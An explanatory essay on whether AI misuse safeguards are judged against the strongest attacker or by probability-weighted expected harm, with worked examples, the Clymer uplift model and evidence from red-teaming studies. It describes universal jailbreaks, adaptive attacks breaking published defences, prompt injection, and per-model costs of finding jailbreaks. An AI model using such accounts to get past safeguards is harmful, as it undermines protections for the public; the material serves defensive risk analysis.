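# Worst-case and probabilistic assumptions about attackers in arguments about AI misuse

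## Two ways to describe the attacker

AI misuse is the deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes. The cases that draw most attention are possible catastrophes, in which a model helps someone make a biological or chemical weapon or mount a large cyberattack. A developer who wants to release a capable model has to argue that such a catastrophe is unlikely enough. That argument depends on assumptions about who the attackers are, what they can do and how hard they will try.

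Security engineers usually assume a capable attacker who studies the defence and adapts to it, and ask whether the defence would stop them. Risk analysts usually assume a population of possible attackers, weight them by number, effort and chance of success, and ask how much harm to expect. The same safeguard can look worthless to the engineer and well worth having to the analyst, even when they agree on the facts about it.

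### What an argument about misuse claims

A draft guideline from the US standards agency, NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025), ties misuse risk to the motives, resources and constraints of malicious people as well as to what the model can do. Causing public harm usually takes several tasks, and a model helps with only some of them, so someone with excellent instructions but no laboratory may still fail.

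A safeguard is any measure that makes an AI system harder to misuse. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical set for an imaginary AI assistant. The developer trains the model to refuse dangerous requests, runs classifiers on users' inputs and the model's answers, checks users' identities, bans accounts that keep making suspicious requests, and pays people who report weaknesses. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to give help its safeguards should block. A universal jailbreak works for nearly all requests the safeguards should block, so anyone who has one can use the model almost as if it had no safeguards.

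A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Clymer and colleagues sketch one for the claim that an AI assistant adds no more than some threshold amount of large-scale harm "in expectation". Expected harm is calculated by multiplying the harm of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results, so a one-in-a-thousand chance of 10,000 deaths counts as ten expected deaths.

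Residual risk and uplift are also easy to confuse. Residual risk is the risk that remains after safeguards are applied. Uplift is the increase in risk due to an AI system, compared with a world without it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the field by more than 100 experts, uses the term "marginal risk" for roughly the same thing. If a model gives instructions that are already in a chemistry textbook, the risk that someone will use the model to poison a neighbour is residual risk. The uplift is close to zero, because the neighbour would be in about as much danger without the model.

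### Why the argument needs an attacker

A threat model states who might attack, what they want, what they can do and how the attack would lead to harm. Machine-learning researchers took the idea from computer security, and *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019) gives the standard reason for requiring a threat model, which is that without one, a claim that a defence works is either unfalsifiable or trivially false. Suppose a developer says only that a filter is "robust". If a tester breaks it, the developer can reply that no real attacker would go to such lengths. A critic can also refute the claim without testing the filter, by imagining an attacker who bribes an engineer to switch it off.

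An attacker's knowledge matters as much as their resources. An adaptive attacker learns how a defence works and changes method to defeat it. *Towards Safe World Models* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI systems that predict how their surroundings will change, applies the rule that a study of one fixed attack on one fixed defence cannot support a claim about attackers who know the defence or can keep trying. For example, a filter that blocks every jailbreak on last year's list may still fail against someone who has read the list and is writing new ones.

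Zhang (2026), in *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, reviewed how developers assess misuse before release and found that they routinely leave their assumptions about attackers implicit, inconsistent or unsupported by evidence. Zhang proposes that developers write down six attributes of the attacker before any testing starts: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisational capacity, operational infrastructure, money and time horizon. The proposal follows the practice in medical trials, where researchers register their analysis before they see the data. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, similarly asks developers in its *Principles for safeguard evaluation* to turn a rule such as "users may not use the model for cyberattacks" into a requirement that safeguards prevent such use, and to name the attackers they have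 in mind.

Two reasonable threat models can differ enormously. Clymer and colleagues describe a "novice actor" with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000. As OpenAI prepared to release gpt-oss, a model that anyone could download and modify, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues imagined an adversary with machine-learning expertise and a computing budget in the millions of dollars (*Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, 2025). A safeguard could stop nearly all of the novices without slowing that adversary at all.

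### The two approaches stated

In the worst-case approach, an analyst judges a safeguard by how well it withstands the strongest attacker within stated limits, regardless of how likely such an attacker is to appear. The analyst sets limits on the attacker's skill, money, time, access and knowledge of the defence, then looks for any attack within those limits that succeeds. A single successful attack is enough for the safeguard to fail.

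Developers cannot rely on real attackers to test their safeguards, so they use a red team, a group of people whose job is to break them. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) explain Google DeepMind's reasoning. They start with what they call a naive argument that if the developer's own testers cannot get a model to help with a harmless stand-in for the real harm, an outsider will not get its help with the real thing. But an outsider may put in far more effort than the testers did, so Shah and colleagues give the red team advantages that an outsider would lack, such as full knowledge of the safeguards, or safeguards set to a looser threshold.

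Even a "worst-case" attacker has limited powers, because an attacker who could do anything would not need the model. Wallace and colleagues, who put "worst-case" in their paper's title, used OpenAI's own training methods to make gpt-oss as dangerous as they could in biology and cybersecurity. They still assumed an adversary who could not train a comparable model from scratch. That limit is necessary because an adversary who could train one would gain little from the release of gpt-oss.

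The probabilistic approach judges a safeguard by the harm expected once attackers are weighted by number, effort and chance of success. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, break the estimate into four factors. For each kind of attack, the yearly figure is in essence:

expected harm = number of attackers × attempts per attacker × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage per success

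The analyst adds up the results over the different kinds of attack, then repeats the calculation for a world in which attackers have little or no help from AI. The difference between the two totals is the uplift. Records of harm caused with AI are scarce, so experts estimate most of the inputs as ranges, and a computer simulation calculates the result from them. The result is a statement of the form "there is an X per cent chance of more than Y dollars of damage a year", which a regulator can compare with a limit.

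A companion paper, *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025), applies the method to nine kinds of cyberattack and finds uplift in seven, but advises against using the exact numbers for decisions yet. The worst-case approach has a weakness too, because choosing its limits also takes judgement. That judgement is easier to miss because it isn't expressed as a precise number.

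The probabilistic approach can be cautious too, because its estimates can use cautious inputs throughout. Clymer and colleagues calculate an expected harm, but they want any error in the underlying estimates to overstate the risk. For instance, their red team should be more competent on average than the novices it stands in for, and at least as well equipped. NIST advises developers to consider a "margin of safety" between the risk they estimate before release and the risk the model may actually pose in use, with a wider margin where the risk is more severe or less certain. However, Clymer and colleagues warn that overly cautious evaluations risk "crying wolf" and burdening companies unnecessarily.

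People can use different approaches for different purposes. NIST asks developers to consider how many malicious actors may exist, as a risk analyst would, and to find out whether an adequately resourced red team can misuse the model, as a security engineer would. The probabilistic analyst multiplies the harm an attacker could do by the attacker's likelihood, while the worst-case analyst ignores that likelihood after setting limits on the attacker.

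### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. Suppose three classes of attacker want to use a model to cause a catastrophe. Attackers in the same class have similar skill, resources, access and persistence. Each year, 100 casual attackers would try for 5 hours each, 10 committed attackers for 50 hours each, and one persistent attacker for 1,000 hours. An attacker who gets the model's help has a 0.001 chance of causing a catastrophe if casual, 0.01 if committed and 0.2 if persistent. The developer can add a safeguard that takes 40 hours to defeat, or a better one that takes 100 hours.

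| Attacker class | People per year | Hours each will spend | Chance of catastrophe, each | Expected catastrophes a year, no safeguard | With 40-hour safeguard | With 100-hour safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casual | 100 | 5 | 0.001 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Committed | 10 | 50 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Persistent | 1 | 1,000 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Total | 111 | | | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

With no safeguard, the expected number of catastrophes is 0.4 a year. The 40-hour safeguard stops the casual attackers and lowers that to 0.3. The 100-hour safeguard also stops the committed ones and lowers it to 0.2.

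A worst-case test with a limit of 1,000 hours of effort covers everyone in the table. Both safeguards fail it, because the persistent attacker gets through either one with hundreds of hours to spare. Under this test, having either safeguard is no better than having none. Under the probabilistic test, the 40-hour safeguard cuts expected harm by a quarter and the 100-hour safeguard cuts it by half.

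Even after crediting the safeguard, a risk analyst with these numbers would not call the system safe, because two expected catastrophes a decade is far above any sensible threshold. The security engineer would agree, but the two would disagree about whether the safeguard is worth having. The analyst would accept a great deal of expense and inconvenience to halve the expected number of catastrophes. The engineer would rather spend the money on something that stops the persistent attacker.

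The worst-case verdict also depends on where the limit is set. If the developer has undertaken to stop only amateurs, leaving professionals to the police and the intelligence services, it might set the limit at 50 hours. The 100-hour safeguard then passes even though the expected number of catastrophes is still 0.2, which makes the worst-case test more lenient than the probabilistic one.

The example simplifies by assuming that people shut out by the safeguard have no chance of causing a catastrophe by other means, so that all of the risk is uplift. It also assumes that a committed attacker can spend 40 of 50 hours on the safeguard and still have the full 0.01 chance of success. In the formal uplift model of Clymer and colleagues, by contrast, hours spent on evasion add to the total time an attacker needs, so even a safeguard that someone has time to defeat lowers that person's chance of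 success.

### What the choice depends on

A small change to the table's column of hours shows where the disagreement comes from. Clymer and colleagues note that people with no harmful aims of their own may find jailbreaks and share them. If one of them posts a universal jailbreak that anyone can copy in minutes, the 100-hour safeguard takes almost no time to get past, and the expected number rises from 0.2 back to 0.4. An estimate made before the post was sound at the time but no longer holds. Can an analyst put probabilities on attackers who learn, adapt and share what they learn, or do the estimates go out of date just when they matter?

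The table also assumes that attackers have a fixed budget of hours and leave when it runs out. Cost-sensitivity is how readily attackers give up or change plans when an attack takes more time, money or risk. If the committed attackers give up after 20 hours of refusals, the 40-hour safeguard does as well as the 100-hour one and leaves 0.2. If the casual attackers keep trying for 45 hours, with the same small chance of success, the 40-hour safeguard achieves nothing and leaves 0.4. All the credit that the probabilistic approach gives an imperfect safeguard depends on some belief about how cost-sensitive attackers are, and hardly anyone has studied these people.

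The single person in the bottom row accounts for half of the risk. If such a person turned up once in ten years instead of every year, the total risk without safeguards would fall to 0.22. The 100-hour safeguard would leave 0.02, so it would remove 91 per cent of the risk instead of half. If the persistent attacker did turn up every year and would cause ten times as much harm as the others, the same safeguard would remove only 9 per cent of the expected harm. The worst-case verdict is the same in all these cases, which defenders can describe as consistency and critics as disregard for the facts. It is hard to decide how much weight to give a rare and highly capable attacker, because the answer depends so heavily on a number that nobody can observe.

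A real developer has no such table, and has to choose safeguards while uncertain, perhaps by a factor of ten or more, about how many attackers there are and how patient and skilled they are. Some decision rules work without a single agreed set of probabilities, but they do not all lead to the same safeguard, so the developer also has to decide which rule to follow.

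## The case for assuming the strongest attacker

A developer who doesn't know who will attack a model can choose safeguards that would hold against the strongest attacker it can reasonably expect, so that it matters less who attacks. Cryptographers have designed ciphers this way since the nineteenth century. Some of their reasons apply to AI misuse much better than others.

### From ciphers to the security mindset

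In 1883 the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs published six requirements for military ciphers, the second of which is now known as Kerckhoffs's principle. In the modern version given in *Kerckhoffs’ Principle* (Petitcolas, 2023), a cipher's security must lie only in its key, and designers should treat everything else about it as public knowledge. The mathematician Claude Shannon shortened the principle to "the enemy knows the system".

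The reasoning is practical. An army can change a stolen key overnight, but to change a stolen method it has to retrain everyone who uses it. Petitcolas concludes more generally that any secret is a possible point of failure, so a system should have few secrets that are easy to replace. He points out elsewhere that designers only have to treat their method as public while they are creating it; they don't have to publish it. An AI company following the same rule could keep the details of its filters secret, which might well slow attackers down, but it wouldn't count the delay when arguing that the filters work.

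Modern cryptographers build the strongest attacker into their definitions. In one standard definition, an attacker picks two messages, the defender tosses a coin to choose one and encrypts it, and the attacker guesses which one it was. The encryption is secure if, for every attacker A within a computing limit,

probability that A guesses correctly ≤ 1/2 + ε(n)

Here n is the length of the key, and ε(n) is a small advantage that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n² or one over any other fixed power of n. The usual limit allows every attacker whose computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of n. Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) explain in *The Attacker Moves Second* that formal definitions of security typically cover all possible attackers who meet such a limit. The probability in the formula is the chance that an attacker guesses right, and the formula doesn't include how likely any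 particular attacker is to appear.

Cryptographers can ignore that likelihood because their defences have a very large margin of safety. A 128-bit key has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible values. An attacker with a million machines, each trying a billion billion values per second, would need about ten million years to try them all. No AI safeguard has a comparable margin. Nasr and colleagues argue that a defence shouldn't count as secure in this sense if a cluster of ordinary AI chips can overcome it in a day.

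In *The Security Mindset*, the cryptographer Bruce Schneier (2008) describes the habit of mind that goes with such definitions. He and a friend once opened a toy ant farm and found a card to post to the manufacturer, which would then send the ants. The friend was surprised that anyone could get ants by post, but Schneier was more interested that the company would send live ants to any address a stranger wrote on the card. Engineers mostly think about how to make things work, while people with a security mindset can't help noticing how someone could make them fail.

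Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, applied the idea to AI in *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017), a fictional dialogue published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He imagines a program that accepts one kilobyte of input and misbehaves on 10¹⁰⁰ of the roughly 10²⁴⁰⁰ possible inputs. Even a billion random inputs a second wouldn't hit a bad one before the end of the universe. An intelligent adversary who understands the program may find one anyway, so the rarity of the bad inputs gives little protection.

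Yudkowsky also separates "ordinary paranoia", imagining attacks and blocking each one, from a deeper skill of relying on fewer assumptions. An ordinary paranoid worries that someone will steal the file of users' passwords, so they encrypt it and hide the key. But the computer can still recover the passwords, and an attacker may be able to make it do so. The better solution is to store only a scrambled version that the computer can check a password against but can't turn back into the password, so nobody has to assume that the file is safe. Yudkowsky applies the same idea to an AI system that might improve itself dangerously fast overnight. When someone replied that such speed was unlikely, Yudkowsky answered that it "shouldn't be your job to guess", because a good design would be safe at any speed.

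That example is about an AI system that is itself dangerous, but the advice also fits misuse. A developer would rather not have to guess how many trained chemists want to poison a city. A model that was never trained on the dangerous material is the closest equivalent to the scrambled password. The AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in October 2026 that filtering the training data of downloadable protein models was effective, though further training by someone else might undo the effect. Most safeguards on today's chatbots are closer to the hidden key, because the model still contains the chemical knowledge and the safeguards have to stop users from getting at it.

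### The argument applied to a hosted model

For AI misuse, the worst-case argument rests on five premises:

1. Attackers look for the weakest point and attack there.
2. They adapt after the developer has fixed the defence.
3. Nobody can observe their skill or numbers in advance.
4. Once somebody finds a method that works, others can reuse it.
5. Attack methods improve.

If all five are true, a safeguard's record against typical attackers or last year's attacks is a poor guide to how well it will work, so the developer should judge it against the strongest attacker within stated limits.

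These premises suit a defender who can act only once, such as an army that has already handed out its cipher machines. But a hosted model runs on the developer's computers, so the developer can watch what users do, ban them and patch weaknesses.

Some leading models are much easier to jailbreak than others, and attackers can choose which to use. In July 2026 the research nonprofit FAR.AI tried 1,500 combinations of known jailbreak techniques on four leading models. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, estimate that finding a universal jailbreak with their tools cost about $58 for Grok 4.5 and $278 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. They found none for Claude Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), estimates that finding one for those two models, if one exists, would probably cost more than $14,000. It also warns that if one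 model refuses an attacker's request, the attacker will probably try several others.

That is a problem for a developer who tests only its own model. If attackers can get equally good help elsewhere for $58, neither jailbreaking the best-protected model nor making it harder to jailbreak changes the danger much. That model's safeguards matter most when it can do something the others can't. Trying several models also carries a risk for the attacker, because every request to a hosted model passes through the developer's computers, whereas someone can work on an intercepted telegram for years without the sender knowing. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* describes a race in which the attacker may find a weak model, give up, or attract the attention of security staff.

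The best-known evidence on adaptation comes from Nasr and colleagues at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere. In October 2025 they reported that adaptive testing broke 12 published defences, most with attack success rates above 90 per cent, though most of the original papers had reported rates near zero. The earlier tests had generally used fixed lists of known attacks, or general-purpose attacks not tailored to the defence. *Revisiting JBShield* (Derya and Sunar, 2026) found something similar with a defence that had a reported failure rate of zero in some settings. Under adaptive testing, it failed up to 53 per cent of the time, while the paper's replacement failed 7 per cent of the time and increased the computation needed for the attack 13-fold.

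Static tests, which replay a fixed set of attacks, can be badly misleading. But a 90 per cent attack success rate in the laboratory doesn't measure real-world risk. Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power and tested whether they could break each defence, not how hard it was, so a defence counted as broken whether it lasted ten minutes or a month.

Only two of the twelve defences were tested mainly against users who wanted harmful answers for themselves. For the other ten, the main test was prompt injection, in which an outsider plants instructions in material that the model reads for an innocent user. Nasr and colleagues also tested the defences outside any service that bans suspicious users, and they accept that filters are useful for stopping unsophisticated or opportunistic attacks.

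After an attacker adapts to a hosted model's defenses, the developer can still respond. As the AI Safety Newsletter reported in *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release* (2026), the US government restricted Claude Fable 5 on June 12, three days after its release, because of a cybersecurity jailbreak. Anthropic suspended the model for everyone, dealt with the jailbreak and restored access on July 1. Developers can also act against individual users. According to OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety*, the company may ban both the offending account and the user's other accounts, and try to stop the person from opening new ones.

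Bans can greatly reduce an attacker's chance of success because attackers usually need many attempts. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests, gives the chance that a single attempt breaks a model's safeguards against chemical misuse. In November 2026 that chance was 1.4 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra and 5.7 per cent for Gemini 4 Neon. If attempts were independent, 50 attempts would have about a 51 per cent chance of succeeding at least once against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 95 per cent chance against Gemini 4 Neon. If the developer permanently banned the attacker after five attempts, the chances would fall to about 7 and 25 per cent. Real attempts aren't independent, since people learn from failure, and a banned user may come back under another name. Even so, a test of the filter alone would miss most of the ban's effect.

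Banning a user can come too late to prevent misuse. Someone who has already copied instructions for a weapon will still have them after the ban. If the attack needs the model's help at every stage, as some cyberattacks may, a ban can interrupt it halfway. A developer that releases a model for anyone to download cannot withdraw access afterwards, which is a good reason to hold such models to a stricter test.

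Uncertainty about attackers' skill and numbers doesn't by itself justify planning for the strongest one, because someone who knows nothing about attackers has no more reason to assume a team of experts than a lone amateur. Timm and colleagues cite cases of lone attackers, terrorist groups and states using AI models, so the possible attackers range widely. The developer of a hosted model learns something about them from the requests it blocks and the accounts it bans, but those records are most complete for clumsy attackers and may miss skilled ones entirely. The developer therefore shouldn't trust a precise estimate of how many skilled attackers there are.

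Reuse gives the developer a better reason, since the teenager may be able to copy what an expert has found. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, reports that a public jailbreak for an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on its successor, DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Other developers do patch, and Timm and colleagues adapted most of the public techniques they used because they expected companies to have blocked the exact versions in circulation. The underlying idea often still works, but adapting it takes some skill. Reuse therefore makes the worst case fairly realistic for a developer that leaves known holes open. If a developer patches quickly, how realistic the worst case is depends on whether the method spreads before the patch arrives.

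### Whether attacks are outrunning defences

Attack methods do improve. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. But defences have improved too, and better attacks support the case for worst-case planning only if defenders can't keep up.

AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it tested by late 2025, but finding them was getting much harder in some areas. Between two models released six months apart, the expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose by a factor of 40, from about 10 minutes to 7 hours according to AISI's Xander Davies (2025) in *State of Jailbreaks*. Davies credited developers' investment in safeguards. More capable models weren't reliably harder to break.

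In January 2026, Anthropic published a stronger version of Constitutional Classifiers, its filters trained to recognise dangerous exchanges. Someone in a public contest had defeated the earlier version with one universal jailbreak. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) reports that testers spent more than 1,700 hours on the new version without finding a universal jailbreak that gave highly detailed answers to all the target questions. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* adds that 198,000 attempts turned up one high-risk vulnerability. A risk analyst would probably be impressed by that rate, but a worst-case analyst would want to know what the vulnerability was and whether others could use it.

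The new version also added roughly 1 per cent to computing costs, compared with 23.7 per cent for the old one, and refused 0.05 per cent of harmless requests in a month of real use. These results weaken the common complaint that safeguards designed for strong attackers make a product slow, expensive and irritating for everyone else. Anthropic still cautions that no AI system on the market has perfectly robust defences.

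FAR.AI's failure to break Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol is also encouraging, but it is not a worst-case result. FAR.AI tested Claude Fable 5 after Anthropic had dealt with the jailbreak that led to the model's suspension. Timm and colleagues also left out methods that adapt to a model's responses, which Nasr and colleagues consider essential.

FAR.AI's sample leaves a lot of room for doubt even about the attacks it included. Of the 1,500 combinations, 1,000 were drawn at random from more than 100 million. If none of 1,000 random draws succeeds, we can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 0.3 per cent of all the combinations would. But 0.3 per cent of 100 million is 300,000, so the test could have missed that many working jailbreaks, and an attacker needs only one. Yudkowsky's point about rare inputs applies here too, except that the attacker has to pay for the search and may be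 banned while doing it.

### Different reasons for assuming the worst

People may assume the worst for different reasons. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris distinguished several of these reasons in a 2021 post, *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*. The post is mainly about AI systems that might work against their makers, but its distinctions are also useful for thinking about human attackers.

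In misuse, the best reason to assume the strongest attacker is that somebody is trying to defeat you. When an intelligent opponent is searching for bad outcomes, it doesn't help that most outcomes are fine. Shlegeris notes that a sceptic then has only a few good replies: that nobody is really searching, that there are no bad outcomes to find, or that any bad outcomes are too hard for the opponent to find. For a hosted model, the last reply is the most promising. It depends on the attacker's costs, and the security researcher Cormac Herley criticises the worst-case model of attackers for leaving those out.

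A separate reason to assume the worst is that bad outcomes may be so common that nobody has to search for them cleverly. Shlegeris had been confusing this with deliberate opposition. Ordinary AI training isn't aimed at producing a dangerous model, so the chance of getting one depends on how common dangerous models are among those that training might produce. This reason applies to jailbreaks only when safeguards are weak. In FAR.AI's random sample, 63 of 1,000 combinations were universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in at least one area of misuse, so an attacker could succeed by luck in an afternoon. None were universal jailbreaks for Claude Fable 5, so an attacker would need skill, persistence or a better method.

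Cryptographers also assume the worst because it makes a problem simpler and its solution more general. They assume that someone is reading every message, even though they don't believe it, because a method that works in that case will work in all the easier ones. The same is broadly true of misuse, since a filter that stops an expert who knows how it works should also stop a novice who doesn't. Shlegeris adds the condition that the pessimistic assumption mustn't make the problem impossible. Cryptographers have ciphers that meet their standard, but AI developers don't yet have safeguards that meet an equally strict one. If developers insist on it, they may have to keep the model off the market, or reject every safeguard without learning which is better.

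Shlegeris calls another reason "Murphyjitsu". If a plan depends on a hundred things going right, and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of going wrong, the chance that at least one does is 63 per cent, so it is worth dealing with dangers that are individually far-fetched. A hosted model can fail in many ways, including through stolen accounts, badly configured filters and staff who miss an alert. This is good advice, but it rests on probabilities, and a risk analyst would give it too.

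Ryan Greenblatt, another AI safety researcher, suggested to Shlegeris that people are too optimistic about their plans. The near-zero failure rates reported for most of the 12 defences that Nasr and colleagues broke are good evidence of this. A developer could correct for this optimism by assuming the worst case, asking outsiders to do the testing, or adding a margin to its estimates.

Mary Phuong, whom Shlegeris also credits, proposed sorting all these reasons by two questions: when you should believe that things will go badly, and when you should concentrate on the cases where they do, whatever you believe. Deliberate opposition bears on the first question. The cryptographer's wish for a general solution bears on the second, and someone can share that wish while thinking a catastrophe very unlikely.

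One reason under the second question counts against assuming the strongest attacker. Shlegeris suggests working on the cases where extra effort makes the most difference. If the chance of success, p, follows an S-shaped logistic curve as effort increases, the gain from a little more effort is proportional to p(1 − p). That is 0.25 when p is 50 per cent and about 0.01 when p is 1 or 99 per cent, so the same small increase in effort achieves roughly 25 times as much at 50 per cent.

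For misuse, p would be the chance that the safeguards stop a given attacker. They will almost certainly stop someone who gives up at the first refusal, but may have almost no chance of stopping a well-funded state laboratory. If all attackers would do equal harm, extra work on safeguards achieves the most against those between these two extremes, and several companies' policies do name a class of attacker below the strongest. A developer would have reason to focus on the state laboratory only if the harm it could do with the model's help were large enough to outweigh the small chance of stopping it.

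## The case for weighting attackers by likelihood

To put its effort where it makes the most difference, a developer has to know how much harm each safeguard prevents. Safeguards cost money to build and run, and they get in the way of harmless users. Even at the 0.05 per cent refusal rate of Anthropic's newer filters, a service that handled a billion harmless requests a day would refuse half a million of them. To decide whether a safeguard is worth having, the developer has to compare these drawbacks with the harm it prevents. It can't make that comparison if it knows only that an expert could get through.

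### Schneier's objections to worst-case thinking

Schneier praised the security mindset in 2008 but later criticized worst-case thinking. In *Worst-Case Thinking* (2010), he describes it as imagining the worst possible outcome and then acting as if it were certain.

Schneier first objects that worst-case thinkers look only at what could go wrong, which leaves out most of a choice's costs and benefits. He also thinks they beg the question by assuming that anyone who proposes an action must prove the worst case impossible. No AI developer could meet that standard, since no amount of testing proves that a model has no universal jailbreak. But Schneier also says that people who propose a change should have to justify it over the status quo. Releasing a model is a change, so on his view the developer still has to justify it, but can do so by arguing about likelihoods.

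Worst-case thinking can also support opposite conclusions. When a volcano in Iceland filled the air with ash in 2010, officials could ground flights because a plane might crash, or allow them because someone might die waiting for a donated organ. A developer can withhold a model that is good at biology because a terrorist might use it, or release it because a vaccine might come too late without it. Imagining the worst outcome of each option doesn't help anyone choose between them. Schneier's last objection is that worst-case thinking "validates ignorance", because people focus on what they can imagine instead of what they know.

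These objections are strongest against someone who fears an attacker without limits. Schneier's main examples were airport security and the fear of terrorism. Security engineers who test AI safeguards limit the attacker's skill and money, and they can point to defences that their testers broke, so it would be unfair to accuse them of relying on imagination. But the objection about burdens still applies to them, because however careful the test, a developer can't tell from a pass or a fail how much inconvenience to impose on everybody else.

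Schneier's two views are consistent, because the security mindset is a way of finding attacks and his complaint is about how people decide what to do about them. Someone with a security mindset noticed that a stranger could use the card in an ant farm to send live ants to somebody else's house. Deciding whether the manufacturer should check every address requires rough estimates of how many people would play the trick, how much harm the ants would do and how much the checks would cost.

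### Scenario, likelihood and consequence

In 1981 Stanley Kaplan and John Garrick, who worked on the safety of nuclear power stations, defined risk as the answers to three questions: what can go wrong, how likely is it, and what would the consequences be? Risk analysts still use this definition. They list scenarios and give each one a likelihood and a consequence. The security mindset helps them list the scenarios but doesn't provide the likelihoods.

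Expected harm reduces the list to a single number, and Kaplan and Garrick warned against keeping only that number. A one-in-a-million chance of a million deaths and the certainty of one death both come to one expected death. Few people would treat them alike, and the full list keeps them distinct.

For AI misuse, the hard part is working out how a safeguard changes the likelihoods. A red team can report that it needed 40 hours to get round a filter, but that isn't a probability. With their uplift model, Clymer and colleagues try to convert such times into probabilities.

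### The uplift model, step by step

The model covers an AI assistant that runs on the developer's computers, and attackers who are novices with less than $30,000. Clymer and colleagues count something as an attempt only if a novice spends more than two weeks on it. The model needs these inputs:

| Input | Meaning | Source |
|---|---|---|
| a | Expected number of attempts a year | Judgement of threat experts |
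| D | Expected damage per successful attempt | Judgement of threat experts |
| T | Time that an attacker will spend on an attempt, which varies from person to person | Judgement of threat experts |
| p₀(t) | Chance of success after time t, with no AI assistant | Judgement of threat experts |
| p₁(t) | The same chance with an unprotected assistant | Experts, using tests of what the assistant can do |
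| Q | Harmful requests an attacker makes per day to an unprotected assistant | Experts, using the same tests |
| E(r) | Time needed to get round the safeguards for r requests | Red-team tests |

To measure E(r), the developer gives its red team a set of harmful requests that experts chose to represent the route to harm. Graders score each answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for as much help as the unprotected assistant would give. Each tester's results form a curve showing how many requests they got answered after a given number of hours. The developer only tells testers when it would have banned them, because constant bans would leave them little time to look for jailbreaks, and it adds the time they would have lost. A separate team measures that time by trying to open new accounts despite the identity checks.

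In any of the situations, with or without AI, the yearly risk is

risk = a × D × ∫ p(t) f(t) dt

where f(t) is the probability density of T. The integral is the average chance of success, taken over attackers who spend different amounts of time. If half the attackers stop after a month and half after a year, it is simply the average of the chances at one month and at one year.

Safeguards enter the model by slowing attackers down. Without safeguards, an attacker needs r/Q days to make r requests. With them, the attacker also needs E(r) days to get round the safeguards, so the success curve with safeguards, p₂, satisfies

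p₂(r/Q + E(r)) = p₁(r/Q)

Suppose an attacker makes three requests a day and needs 300 answers. With an unprotected assistant that takes 100 days. If getting round the safeguards takes another 200 days, the attacker is only as likely to have succeeded by day 300 as they would have been by day 100 without safeguards. The uplift is the risk calculated with p₂ minus the risk calculated with p₀. (In their formula for risk without AI, Clymer and colleagues print the curve for the unprotected assistant, but their definitions call for p₀.)

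The model rests on six assumptions:

1. Novices can cause large-scale harm by this route only if they spend at least two weeks on it.
2. The number of attempts a year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
3. Each attempt is independent of the others.
4. The assistant affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
5. Novices make the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unprotected assistant.
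6. Novices aim for a fixed number of requests a day and gain little from making more.

Clymer and colleagues say that some of these assumptions are false but that a developer can make all of them conservative. For example, if the number of attempts may rise, the developer can enter a higher number. It is harder to correct for novices who notice which questions the filters miss and change their plans to rely on those. They would need less time than E(r), so the safeguards would look better than they are.

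Because this argument counts only harm from novices, a developer using it has to show separately that the assistant can't add much risk by helping anyone else. The total would leave out harm from helping a well-funded group, for example.

### A worked case

In this invented case, novices make 10 attempts a year and each success kills 1,000 people. Half the attackers stop after 100 days and half after 300. As in the example of the 300 answers, the safeguards make attackers spend two days on evasion for every day of useful work.

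| Situation | Chance of success for those who stop at 100 days | Chance of success for those who stop at 300 days | Expected deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI assistant | 0 | 0.005 | 25 |
| Unprotected assistant | 0.01 | 0.05 | 300 |
| Assistant with safeguards | 0 | 0.01 | 50 |

For the unprotected assistant, the calculation is 10 × 1,000 × (½ × 0.01 + ½ × 0.05) = 300. The bottom row and the row above it both have 0.01 because 300 days with safeguards are equivalent to 100 days without them.

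An unprotected assistant would add 275 deaths a year to the 25 that would happen anyway. With safeguards it adds 25, so the safeguards prevent 91 per cent of the added deaths. A security engineer who tested the safeguards against an attacker with 300 days to spare would fail them, and would be right that such an attacker still gets useful help, because the assistant doubles the attacker's chance of success.

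The calculation also suggests how much the safeguards are worth. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) uses US emergency planners' value of about $8.75 million per life. At that value, preventing 250 deaths a year justifies costs of up to about $2.2 billion a year, including the cost to users whose harmless requests the filters refuse. A further safeguard that removed all of the remaining uplift would prevent another 25 deaths a year, so it would be worth at most about $220 million a year. If it would cost users $1 billion a year in lost work, the developer should leave it out and look for a cheaper one, or consider whether the remaining 25 deaths are a reason not to release the assistant.

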